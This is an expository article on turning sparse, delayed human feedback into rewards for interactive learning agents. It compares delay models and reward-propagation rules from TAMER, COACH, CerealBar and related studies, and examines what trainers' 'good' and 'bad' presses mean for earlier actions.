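# Propagating sparse human feedback to earlier actions in interactive learning

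## Why human feedback leaves many actions without a reward

In interactive learning from human feedback, a person trains a computer program, called an agent, by watching it act on a screen and telling it how it is doing. The agent might be a robot, a game character or a piece of software. Now and then the person presses one button for "good" or another for "bad". Each press, together with its time, is a feedback signal. A training procedure converts these signals into rewards. A reward is a number attached to one action, usually +1 or −1. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in each situation. Training changes the policy to make actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely.

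People press feedback buttons much less often than agents act. An action that nobody comments on gets no reward, so an agent trained only on this feedback learns nothing from it. One remedy is to give such an action the reward of a later action, a few steps on. If the person says "good" now, the steps that led here were probably good too. Such rules are simple to write down, but they assume that a person's verdict on one action also holds for the actions before it, which is not always true.

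### Credit assignment, with and without a person watching

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions a reward should count for or against. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Minsky and describes it as distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. For example, losing a game after forty moves shows an agent that something went wrong, but not which move was responsible.

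Credit is hard to assign when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, as it often does for agents built on language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these agents' tasks run from ten to more than a hundred turns, and the only reward is often based on whether the task succeeded. If training spreads that outcome evenly over the whole run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on this and closely related problems, all from January 2024 to July 2026. The problem was still open in October 2026, when *From Outcomes to Steps* called converting sparse outcomes into reliable credit for intermediate actions a central challenge.

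A person who watches the agent makes it much easier to tell which action deserves credit or blame. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) used this idea in a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). An attentive trainer can look at an action or a short run of actions, think ahead to the consequences, and respond within a small window of time. If move twelve is a blunder, the trainer can mark it as one right away, so nobody has to work that out from a defeat at move forty. A TAMER agent therefore learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the best prediction, without adding up long-run rewards. In the puzzle game Tetris, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. One method that learned from the game's own score took 120 games to reach 50 lines, although others cleared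 hundreds of thousands after several thousand games.

But even Knox and Stone wrote that assigning credit within the small window is "a challenge in itself", and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same words about aligning feedback with actions. Part of the difficulty is finding the action that a press was about, and part concerns the actions that drew no press.

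Some agents act too fast for trainers to label single actions. In Knox and Stone's second test, where a simulated car had to rock its way out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that trainers also need time to look before judging, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that trainers in several earlier studies gave less and less feedback as training went on, either from fatigue or because the agent's behaviour had improved and further praise seemed redundant. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better.

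These gaps do less harm than one might expect, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. In their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an action without feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent only learns more slowly. TAMER also skips the update when the trainer is silent, because silence may mean either inattention or satisfaction. The agent misses a chance to learn from the action but doesn't learn anything false. Any method that fills the gap gives the agent more data but risks teaching it something false.

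### The CerealBar study

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) is the fullest test of such a method with people giving instructions. It uses CerealBar, a game that Suhr, Yan and colleagues built for *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019). Two players, a leader and a follower, move around a three-dimensional landscape and collect cards by stepping on them. The pair earns a point for each set of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and count. The leader sees the whole map but has only five steps per turn. The follower has ten steps but sees only what is in front of it, and cannot reply to the leader. The leader therefore has good reason to give the follower the longer errands, and has to do so in words.

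In Suhr and Artzi's study, an agent plays the follower and the leader is always human, whereas people played both roles in the 2019 games that supplied the original data. The leader types an instruction in English, and the agent then draws one action at a time from its policy: FORWARD, BACKWARD, LEFT, RIGHT, or STOP, which ends the instruction. While watching these actions, the leader can give positive or negative feedback at any time by pressing one of two buttons or keys. Leaders may press several times between two actions or not at all, and they are also busy with their own part of the game.

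Suhr and Artzi found that only about 63.1% of the agent's actions received feedback, and they described the rest as "essentially thrown out as training data". Discarding this data is expensive, since their longer experiment cost $15,944.45 for 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, or about 34 cents an instruction. Without some remedy, the agent would have learned nothing from more than a third of its actions.

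The 63.1% figure is probably also higher than ordinary use would produce, because the leaders were paid crowd workers with an incentive to give feedback. The task description asked them for at least a few signals per instruction, and to enter the better-paid expert group they had to give feedback on at least 75% of instructions. One press was enough for an instruction to count, so many actions could still go without feedback, but the rule did discourage long silences. People using a household robot would have no such incentive. The incentive may also explain why feedback did not taper off as it had in earlier studies. Over eleven rounds, the share of actions with positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3%, while the share with negative feedback fell from 10.1% to 4.7%. If few actions received both, the share with any feedback rose from roughly 55% to 65%.

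Leaders may wait to give feedback because they can't yet tell whether an action was a mistake. If the follower turns and sets off in some direction, the leader may need to see several more steps before deciding that the turn was wrong and pressing "bad". That press also reflects the leader's judgment of the turn, even though it comes too late to be assigned to it, so there is a case for applying the feedback to earlier actions that received none.

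### An example with ten actions

In an invented example, the leader types "go round the pond and wait by the trees", and the follower carries out the instruction in ten actions, ending with STOP. Ten is close to the average of 8.5 actions per instruction in the 2019 games between people, where the median was 8 and the maximum 50. The leader presses "good" on action 4, when the follower has clearly picked the right way round the pond, and "bad" on action 9.

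By action 7 the follower is among the trees and could stop. Instead, it turns away on action 8 and takes a step in the new direction on action 9. It is still close enough to the trees for STOP to be correct on action 10, so only actions 8 and 9 were wrong.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (STOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback signal | none | none | none | good | none | none | none | none | bad | none |
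| In truth | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Both presses are accurate and give actions 4 and 9 a direct reward, meaning one computed from feedback on that action itself. The other eight actions have none. Of these, a trainer would most like to recover a reward for action 8, where the follower went wrong.

### What the heuristic takes from the eligibility trace

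Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has long had a device for passing a reward back to earlier actions. An eligibility trace is a decaying record of recent actions. Each time the agent acts, the training procedure adds that action to the record. At every later step everything in the record shrinks by a factor λ, the decay, which lies between 0 and 1. When a reward arrives, training changes the choice of every action in the record at once, each in proportion to what is left of it. Arumugam and colleagues write the trace for a policy like this:

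e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

Here e is the trace, π is the policy, and a is the action the agent just took in situation s. The last term is the direction to move the policy's internal settings to make a more likely in s. When a person gives feedback, the procedure moves the settings a small distance along e for "good" and against it for "bad". An action taken k steps before the latest one has weight λ^k, so only the latest action counts when λ = 0, and all actions count equally when λ = 1.

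In the ten-action example, with λ = 0.9, the "bad" on action 9 counts against action 9 with weight 1, action 8 with weight 0.9, action 5 with weight 0.66 and action 4 with weight 0.59. Action 4 also received its own "good", so its net credit is about +0.41. The trace assigns blame to action 8, which was at fault, but also to actions 5, 6 and 7, which were fine. Decay reduces the blame more for earlier actions but doesn't remove it.

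The classical form of the device also has a value function, which is a running estimate of how much reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards. The trace then passes back the amount by which events turned out better or worse than this estimate, so a reward that the agent fully expected changes nothing.

Suhr and Artzi say that eligibility traces inspired their heuristic, but the two are only loosely similar. The heuristic, which can be called the next-reward rule, gives an unrewarded action the reward of the next rewarded action, if there is one within eight steps. A reward assigned this way is a propagated reward. The rule keeps the central idea of eligibility traces, that a later reward can reach earlier actions. But the reward does not decay with distance. An action eight steps back gets the full +1 or −1, and an action nine steps back gets nothing. The rule also does not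 sum rewards. Each action takes its reward from only one place, so action 4 in the example would keep its "good" regardless of the later "bad". Finally, the rule has no value function, though COACH had already replaced that with the person's feedback.

These omissions fit the way Suhr and Artzi train the agent. They treat learning as a contextual bandit problem, in which each action is trained only on its own immediate reward. They propagate rewards beforehand, when they turn feedback into training data. This keeps the learning step simple, but it means the heuristic has to do all the credit assignment over time. The training procedure treats an action with a propagated reward of −1 exactly as if the leader had pressed "bad" on that action.

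### Coverage and the reward error rate

Two numbers describe the result of any such rule. Coverage is the share of actions that receive a reward. The reward error rate is the share of rewarded actions whose reward has the wrong sign, according to a careful judge. This rate excludes actions without a reward, so a method can keep it low by rewarding very few actions.

In the example, direct rewards alone give a coverage of 2 in 10, which is much sparser than the CerealBar average, and a reward error rate of zero. Propagating the "bad" on action 9 back one step gives action 8 a reward of −1, which is correct, so coverage rises to 3 in 10 and the error rate stays at zero. Propagating it one step further gives action 7 a reward of −1 as well. Coverage is now 4 in 10, but action 7 was right, so one reward in four has the wrong sign. This error comes entirely from propagating correct feedback too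 far.

The error rate after propagation is the average of the error rates of direct and propagated rewards, weighted by the number of each, so it rises whenever propagated rewards are wrong more often than direct ones. There is good reason to expect this, because a direct reward is correct if the person judged one action correctly, while a propagated reward is correct only if the earlier action also deserves the same judgment. Suhr and Artzi nevertheless report that coverage rose from 63.1% to 82.2% while the error rate stayed at about 7.0%, which is surprising if propagated rewards are less accurate.

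Mistaken key presses increase the risk. Without propagation, a leader who presses the wrong key gives one action the wrong reward. If the leader presses "bad" by mistake, and the rule copies that feedback to five correct actions just before it that had no feedback, six actions get the wrong reward.

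## Matching a feedback signal to the action it was about

Propagation copies rewards from actions that already have one, so a training procedure must first decide which action each key press was about. People press late, so by the time a CerealBar leader has noticed a wrong turn, judged it and pressed the key, the follower may have begun its next action. A procedure that matched every press to the action on the screen at that moment would often assign the feedback to the wrong action, and propagation would then copy the error to earlier actions.

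### A fixed shift of 0.2 seconds

Suhr and Artzi subtract a constant from the time of each press and look up which action was under way at the resulting moment. Each "good" counts as +1 and each "bad" as −1, and the reward for action i is

rᵢ = sgn Σ { fⱼ : wᵢ < tⱼ − d ≤ wᵢ₊₁ }

Here fⱼ is one feedback signal, tⱼ is the time of the press, wᵢ is the time at which action i begins, and d is the response delay, set to 0.2 seconds. The function sgn keeps only the sign of the sum. An action begins when its animation starts on the leader's screen, so d has to cover only the leader's reaction time, not the time the computer took to choose the action.

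Only the sign of the summed feedback is kept, so five presses of "good" on one action have the same effect as one, and two of "good" with one of "bad" still give +1. One press of each sums to zero, so the action gets no reward and produces no training example, just as if the leader had given no feedback. Under the next-reward rule, such an action can therefore receive the reward given to a later one.

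Suppose four actions start at 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 seconds, and the leader presses "bad" at 1.5 seconds. The third action has been on the screen for only 0.1 seconds, too short for anyone to see it and react. Subtracting 0.2 seconds from the time of the press gives 1.3 seconds, which falls during the second action, so that action gets the −1. Without the shift, the third action would get it.

With actions this long, the shift changes which action gets credit only for presses in the first 0.2 seconds of an action, about 29% of them if presses fall evenly. The length also allows for slower reactions. If the leader responds to the start of an action, the formula credits the right action for any delay between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds. But if the leader waits to see where the follower ends up, the next action is already starting, and any reaction slower than 0.2 seconds is credited to that next action.

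### Dividing a press among fast actions

A constant delay works poorly when actions are much shorter than the spread in people's reaction times. Actions in Knox and Stone's car task lasted 150 milliseconds, so if a trainer reacted a quarter of a second slower on one press than on another, the match would be off by one or two actions. Knox and Stone therefore replaced the constant with a probability distribution over the delay. They assumed that the trainer was responding to a single action and calculated how likely each recent action was to be that one.

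Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds, and count time backwards from the press. If an action began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, its credit is

c = ∫ₑᵇ f(x) dx

An action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to something that happened during that action. The credits of all recent actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, reasoning that nobody responds faster.

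The distribution used for the car was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which makes the integral easy. An action's credit is the time it overlaps with that window, divided by 0.4 seconds. If the latest action began 0.15 seconds before the press, the credits are as follows.

| Action | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
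| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit, although it was on the screen when the trainer gave feedback. In Tetris, where the agent made less than one move per second, Knox and Stone used no delay model and assigned each piece of feedback to the latest move.

TAMER uses the credits to train its model of the trainer's feedback. After a "good" in the car example, it averages the model's predictions for the three credited actions, weighted by their credits, and adjusts the model to bring that average closer to +1. One press isn't enough to determine which of the three actions deserved the praise. Over many presses, the same action is credited alongside different actions, so the model can gradually distinguish an action that usually precedes praise from one that was close in time by chance.

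Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, kept the integral but changed what it does. Their version uses a neural network to learn from game images, and its error for each action is

c × (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²

In the car example, this would pull the prediction for each of the three actions towards the full +1, more strongly where the credit is higher. Warnell and colleagues thought this better fitted the idea that a trainer's signal applies to individual actions. They also expected each signal to correspond to several recent actions, whereas Knox and Stone had assumed a single target.

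Their window was also much wider, running from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the press. The bowling game showed about 20 frames per second with one action per frame, so each press applied to about 76 actions. Trainers gave a signal roughly every 25 frames, so a typical action fell inside about three windows. Four seconds is very long for a reaction time, and a window that wide comes close to propagation because it trains the agent on the same feedback for almost four seconds of play. The agents still learned, and after 15 minutes with a trainer, most of them bowled better than the trainer did. But Warnell and colleagues changed the network, the error formula and the reuse of old feedback all at once, so their results don't show whether the wide window helped.

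### How long people take to respond

The lower limit of 0.2 seconds has some support from psychology. Knox and Stone took it from a 1984 study by William Hockley, who timed people as they searched for items on a display or in memory. Harder visual searches shifted the whole distribution of response times later, while harder memory searches left the fastest responses almost unchanged but lengthened the slow tail. A larger constant delay can correct for the first effect but not the second, because some presses still come soon after the event and others much later. A leader who has to remember an instruction while watching the follower is probably subject to both effects.

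MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an action and its feedback at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) reports a reaction delay of about 660 milliseconds, or 20 time steps, in people giving feedback to a robot's control system. The COACH robot also chose an action every 33 milliseconds, but MacGlashan and colleagues matched each feedback signal to the action six steps earlier. This corrected for 0.198 seconds of delay, less than a third of the 2017 figure. They relied on an eligibility trace to reach older actions.

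*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses the longest fixed delays. Its trainers rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a panel instead of pressing buttons. After trying the games themselves, Zhang and colleagues shifted all ratings 2 seconds earlier in a bowling game and 1 second earlier in two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. They acknowledged that the delay varies between people but used the same value for all 50 trainers in a given game.

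Using a fixed shift of 1 second may have favoured some trainers over others. Trainers with quicker reflexes produced better agents in Hide-and-Seek, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that these trainers' feedback lined up better with the agent's actions. This is plausible, but the shift suits people whose delay is close to 1 second and would move a much faster person's ratings back too far. Quick people may also be better at judging a fast game.

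In Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues used a delay of one step, described as "just over 1s". But a footnote in the same paper gives the agent's speed as four actions per second, which would make one step a quarter of a second. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a simulated person and assumed that a signal was equally likely to be zero, one or two steps late.

| Method | Assumed delay | Actions matched to one signal |
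|---|---|---|
| CerealBar agent | 0.2 s, constant | 1 |
| TAMER, car task | 0.2 to 0.6 s, uniform | 3 or 4 |
| COACH | 0.198 s, constant (6 steps) | 1, before the eligibility trace |
| Deep COACH | 1 step, constant | 1, before the eligibility trace |
| Deep TAMER | 0.2 to 4 s, uniform | about 76 |
| DQN-TAMER | 0, 1 or 2 steps, equally likely | 3 |
| GUIDE, bowling | 2 s, constant | 1 |
| GUIDE, maze games | 1 s, constant | 1 |

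Papers use different time windows even for the same method. When Arumugam and colleagues ran Deep TAMER for comparison, they ended its window at 2 seconds instead of 4, and Zhang and colleagues ended it at 1 second in the maze games. Some of this variation makes sense because the games differ in speed and in how quickly a mistake becomes visible. But most of these values seem to come from informal tuning or earlier papers, and only a few from timing the people who gave the feedback.

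*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which a small change in the assumed distribution of feedback times had a large effect on performance. It also describes avoiding this problem by pausing the agent at every step until the person has had time to respond. Pausing suits a simulation better than a robot in motion, and it would slow a game like CerealBar, in which leaders have their own moves to make.

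### What happens when training ignores the delay

Arakawa and colleagues tested delayed feedback with a simulated observer in place of a person. The agent moved through a maze on an 8-by-8 grid, starting five steps from the goal. The observer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the delayed condition, 30% of the signals arrived on time, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. A learner that matched every signal to the latest action would therefore match 70% of them to the wrong action.

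One of the learners did this. It was a DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a neural network to estimate long-run rewards, and it added the observer's feedback to the maze's own reward. It learned better than a DQN that received no feedback when the feedback was immediate, but only about as well when the feedback was delayed. Arakawa and colleagues wrote that feedback could have a "negative" effect on an agent that ignores delay, but their maze results support the weaker claim that such feedback becomes useless.

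Their own method, DQN-TAMER, allowed for delay and did best. It learned one model from the maze's reward and another from the observer's feedback, and matched each signal to the last three actions. It assumed a probability of a third for each action instead of the true 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but this did little visible harm. That result seems to be only weak evidence against the survey's warning about small changes, because the assumed window covered exactly the delays that could occur and its average of 1 step was close to the true average of 0.8. A window that missed the true delay altogether would have been a harder test. DQN-TAMER's separate use of the maze's reward also helped it, so the delay model explains only part of its success.

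People also respond late for reasons other than reaction time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies supervisors who take over the controls when an agent errs. In its driving simulations, the human experts sometimes failed to react in time, and at other times saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see whether it would recover. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay using a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated supervisor, with training datasets of equal size. Agents trained on prompt interventions received an average reward of 4,165, compared with 3,714 for average delay and 3,343 for long delay.

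A takeover contains more information than a button press because it also shows the agent what to do instead. A late takeover mostly shows how to escape from trouble, whereas a press doesn't demonstrate anything, whether early or late. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to presses, but the difficulty of finding the cause does. When Zhu and colleagues treated all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, the agent performed poorly, which suggested to them that those steps were a mixture of good and bad.

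Zhu and colleagues solved this by asking the expert after each takeover to rate how serious the situation had become, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash. In the highway simulation, an agent trained with these ratings travelled 928 units on average. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the levels of lateness they had asked the experts to aim for, the average fell to 706, still further than the 510 units travelled by an agent that only imitated the expert. A rough rating from the person who took over late can therefore be more useful than a value fixed in advance.

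### Unknown targets and missing feedback

Delay correction estimates which action a press was about, but it doesn't supply feedback for actions that drew no press. If Suhr and Artzi had known each leader's exact reaction time, they could have moved some rewards to different actions, but about the same number of actions would have had a reward.

Delayed feedback and missing feedback can occur separately. If a game pauses after every action, it is clear which action a button press refers to, but the person may still give no feedback. In GUIDE, the person rates every moment of play, but each rating lags by a second or two, so its designers had to correct for the delay but did not have to fill in missing ratings.

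The two problems also require different assumptions. A credit of 0.375 in TAMER means there is a 37.5% chance that the trainer was responding to that action. Propagating a reward assumes that an earlier action deserves the same judgment even though the person was responding to something else. Measuring people's reaction times can support the TAMER credit but not the propagated reward, which depends on how the agent was behaving. Very wide windows, such as the 4 seconds in Deep TAMER, rely on both assumptions.

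Deliberate waiting falls between the two. In the ten-action example, the "bad" on action 9 may have been the leader's late response to the wrong turn at action 8. Increasing d by the length of one action would move this press to action 8, but it would also move the leader's prompt presses to the wrong actions, so no constant d can be right for both.

### How a wrong delay shows up in the data

Suppose that the leader in that example had commented accurately on all ten actions, but the procedure matched each signal to the action after the one it was about. Actions 2 to 7 would still correctly get "good", because each follows another good action. Action 8, the wrong turn, would get the "good" meant for action 7. Action 9 would get the "bad" meant for action 8, which would be correct because action 9 was also bad. Action 10, a correct STOP, would get the "bad" meant for action 9. Two of the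 nine rewards would be wrong, both at points where the follower's behaviour changed.

The reward error rate can therefore be low even when the assumed delay is wrong. By the end of Suhr and Artzi's longer experiment, about thirteen times as many actions had positive feedback as negative, so a signal assigned one action late usually went to an action that also deserved praise. Negative rewards are a better test of the delay. In the example above, half of them are wrong, and if the follower had made a single isolated mistake, the only negative reward would have gone to a correct action. A researcher who has hand-checked some actions can recompute the rewards with several values of d and see which best matches the checks, especially for negative rewards and the first action after each change.

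A large cluster of presses within 0.2 seconds of the start of an action shows, even without hand-checking, that the procedure needs a shift, because presses that early are almost certainly about an earlier action. When all actions last equally long, however, a plot of press times looks the same for a given delay as for that delay plus the length of one action. The first action after a pause avoids this ambiguity because the person has no recent earlier action to respond to.

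Mismatched feedback sometimes first shows up in the agent's behaviour. When Arumugam and colleagues trained Deep TAMER to patrol the edge of a room in Minecraft, the agent got stuck turning one way and then back again. They traced this to overlapping feedback windows. Each signal was applied to actions taken 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier, so a signal about a left turn could also be applied to a right turn made shortly before, and the next signal could be applied to both again. The agent then received much the same feedback for two opposite actions and had little basis for choosing between them.

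## Deciding what the feedback says about earlier actions

After a training procedure matches a press to an action, it still has to determine whether the press also applies to earlier actions, which depends on what the person meant. In the ten-action example, the leader's "bad" press on action 9 could have meant at least four things.

| What "bad" on action 9 means | What follows for actions 1 to 8 |
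|---|---|
| A payoff: this step cost something | Each of them helped to bring about the cost and should share it |
| A label: this action was wrong | Nothing, unless an earlier action was wrong too |
| An advantage: this was worse than what the agent usually does here | Nothing, on average |
| A verdict on a stretch: the last few actions were bad | The same "bad" for every action in the stretch |

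The next-reward rule fits the last reading best.

### A payoff for the latest step

Reinforcement learning normally treats a reward as a payoff, like points in a game. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its payoffs from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later payoffs count. At γ = 0 only the next payoff matters, and at γ = 1 all payoffs count equally.

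Under this reading, an action's value includes later rewards, so those rewards have to be propagated back to it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. From the starting point, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better when γ is above 0.6. An agent trained only on immediate rewards would go right whatever the value of γ. The next-reward rule would not change this, because the step to the left already has a reward of 4.

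People rarely seem to mean their feedback this way. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each person watched 24 separate moves by different dogs and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, coded from −1 to +1. Six of these moves together formed a loop back to the starting tile. The feedback for the loop totalled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog trained to maximise its total feedback would therefore have kept repeating the loop instead of entering the house.

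Only one participant gave feedback in a pattern suited to such a dog. Yet 92% of participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so the others did not simply assume that dogs ignore the future. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three further sets of experiments, some with algorithms that learned from the participants as they taught. These experiments again showed a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate which actions were correct.

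### A label for a single action

If "good" means "that action was right" and "bad" means "that action was wrong", the agent needs only the label on an action to learn what to do in that situation. A propagated label is then a guess that an earlier action was as good or bad as a later one.

Copying feedback to earlier actions is much safer for praise than for blame. If 90% of an agent's actions are right and its mistakes fall at random, a "good" copied to an earlier action is correct 90% of the time, but a copied "bad" is correct only 10% of the time. Real mistakes often come in runs, as with actions 8 and 9 in the example, so copied blame will usually be correct more often than this 10% baseline.

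In the 2015 study, 17 participants gave feedback that closely matched the label reading. Another 17 praised the dog for being in a permitted place, so they praised it on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues called this "state training" and suggested that these people may have been teaching an intermediate lesson first. This kind of praise could be copied to earlier steps on the path without changing its meaning, but it would not teach the dog which way to walk.

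### A judgement against the agent's usual behaviour

A person may also press "good" to mean "better than you usually do here". This corresponds to the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions its policy might choose there. Suppose one action has a Q of 10 and the other a Q of 4, and the agent picks each half the time. V is then 7, and the advantages (Q − V) are +3 and −3. Once the agent picks the better action 80% of the time, V rises to 8.8 and the advantages become +1.2 and −4.8. The person now praises the better action less, because they have come to expect it, and criticizes the worse one more.

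MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge in this relative way. Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, "alright" dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had, and the dog behaved accordingly for two runs. On the third run every dog took the "alright" route. The table gives the feedback on the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to +50.

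| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step usually received praise after bad behaviour and blame otherwise, which a fixed label for that step cannot explain. The advantage does not fit perfectly either, because a dog that carries on as before has an advantage of about zero, yet the "alright" dogs received clearly negative feedback. Their mean feedback was lower than that of the good dogs, though not significantly so. Participants may have combined judgements of whether the dog had improved and whether its route was right.

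An agent can unlearn correct behavior if it misinterprets relative feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then moved forward because TAMER had treated this small reward as a new estimate of the value of staying still, and that estimate was lower than the one for moving.

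For propagation, what matters is that advantages average zero over the agent's own choices. In the example above, 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 4.8 = 0. Whatever situation an earlier action leads to, the expected advantage of the next choice there is zero, and the same holds for every choice after it:

E[ A(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) | sₜ, aₜ ] = 0 for every k > 0

Adding later advantages to an earlier action's credit therefore leaves that credit unchanged on average and only makes it noisier. The later advantages are uncorrelated, so eight of them add about eight times the variance of one. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gives a related result for ordinary rewards. If a designer adds the discounted change in V over each step to that step's reward, the expected later rewards, given an earlier action, are zero, so the action's whole effect appears in its immediate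 reward.

The next-reward rule passes back one later reward to an earlier action instead of a sum of later rewards. If that reward is an advantage, its average is zero no matter how good the earlier action was. The rule therefore increases coverage, but on average the agent learns nothing from the extra rewards.

The average is zero only if the agent chose its actions with the policy the person was judging it against. Suppose the person judges against the 80% policy, but the recorded actions come from an older policy that chose each action half the time. The average is then 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 4.8 = −1.8, so an earlier action that tends to lead to this situation gets undeserved blame.

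Buttons that record only "good" or "bad" also keep the feedback from averaging zero. With +1 for the better action and −1 for the worse, the average is +0.6 under the policy that chooses the better action 80% of the time. An earlier action then gains credit for leading to situations that the agent already handles well, whether or not it was a good action. CerealBar leaders gave far more positive than negative feedback, so their later signals cannot have averaged zero, even if each leader judged the follower against its usual behaviour.

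### A verdict on a whole stretch

Sometimes a person means to comment on everything the agent has just done. MacGlashan and colleagues borrowed a method from animal training, leading an animal through a new task with a lure. Their trainer first taught a robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. The trainer then gave a single reward of +4 to reinforce turning to face the cylinder, moving towards it and stopping there. COACH applied the +4 through a trace that faded much more slowly than the one for ordinary presses, and the robot then went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER failed at this task, as the researchers had expected, because it has no way to reinforce a long run of actions.

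Feedback of this kind applies to every action in the stretch, so there is no reason to give earlier actions in it less weight. But it is hard to know where the stretch began. The robot's trainer was one of the researchers and knew that the +4 would apply to actions a long way back. A CerealBar leader has the same two buttons for a single step and for a long errand, so the button press doesn't show where the stretch began.

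In effect, the next-reward rule applies each press to every action since the previous press, up to a limit of eight steps. In the ten-action example, the "good" on action 4 would apply to actions 1 to 4, which were all correct. The "bad" on action 9 would apply to actions 5 to 9, although only actions 8 and 9 were wrong.

Some errors remain even when the starting point is correct. A leader may reasonably say "good" to an errand that included one wasted turn, and that turn would receive the same +1 as the rest.

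### E-COACH and the need for constant feedback

Designers seldom know which meaning a trainer has in mind, so Shah and colleagues looked for an algorithm that would work under several. Their variant of COACH, called E-COACH (for "episodic"), makes two updates after each action:

e ← e + ∇ log π(a | s)

θ ← θ + αγᵗfe

Here θ is the policy's internal settings, α is the size of the learning step, f is the feedback, and t is the number of steps since the start of the episode (one attempt at the task). The trace e never fades, which is equivalent to λ = 1, but feedback counts for less the later it comes in the episode.

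Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges when the feedback is a reward, a label or an advantage. They did not consider feedback that judges a stretch of several actions. E-COACH credits each action with all the feedback from that action to the end of the episode, discounted by how much later it came. This total is the return if the feedback is a reward, but if the feedback is an advantage, the later terms average zero and the total averages to the action's own advantage.

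In one analysis, a right action is labelled 1 and a wrong one 0. An agent that is right at every step collects a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mistake permanently removes a term. The policy with the highest total is therefore the one the trainer wants, so labels can be propagated safely when the agent adds up all of them. However, copying one label to an earlier action is wrong whenever the two actions differ in quality and training uses only immediate rewards.

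Convergence here means reaching either a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves it, or a saddle point, where progress can stall even though improvement is still possible. The proofs do not guarantee the best policy overall. Another theorem shows that if every policy that is best according to the feedback is also best for the task, then a policy close to one of these will do nearly as well as possible on the task.

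Shah and colleagues also ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs of 150 episodes for each. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with labels but poorly with payoffs, because it ignores later rewards. It also had difficulty with advantages, though Shah and colleagues noted that it had done well with them in earlier experiments.

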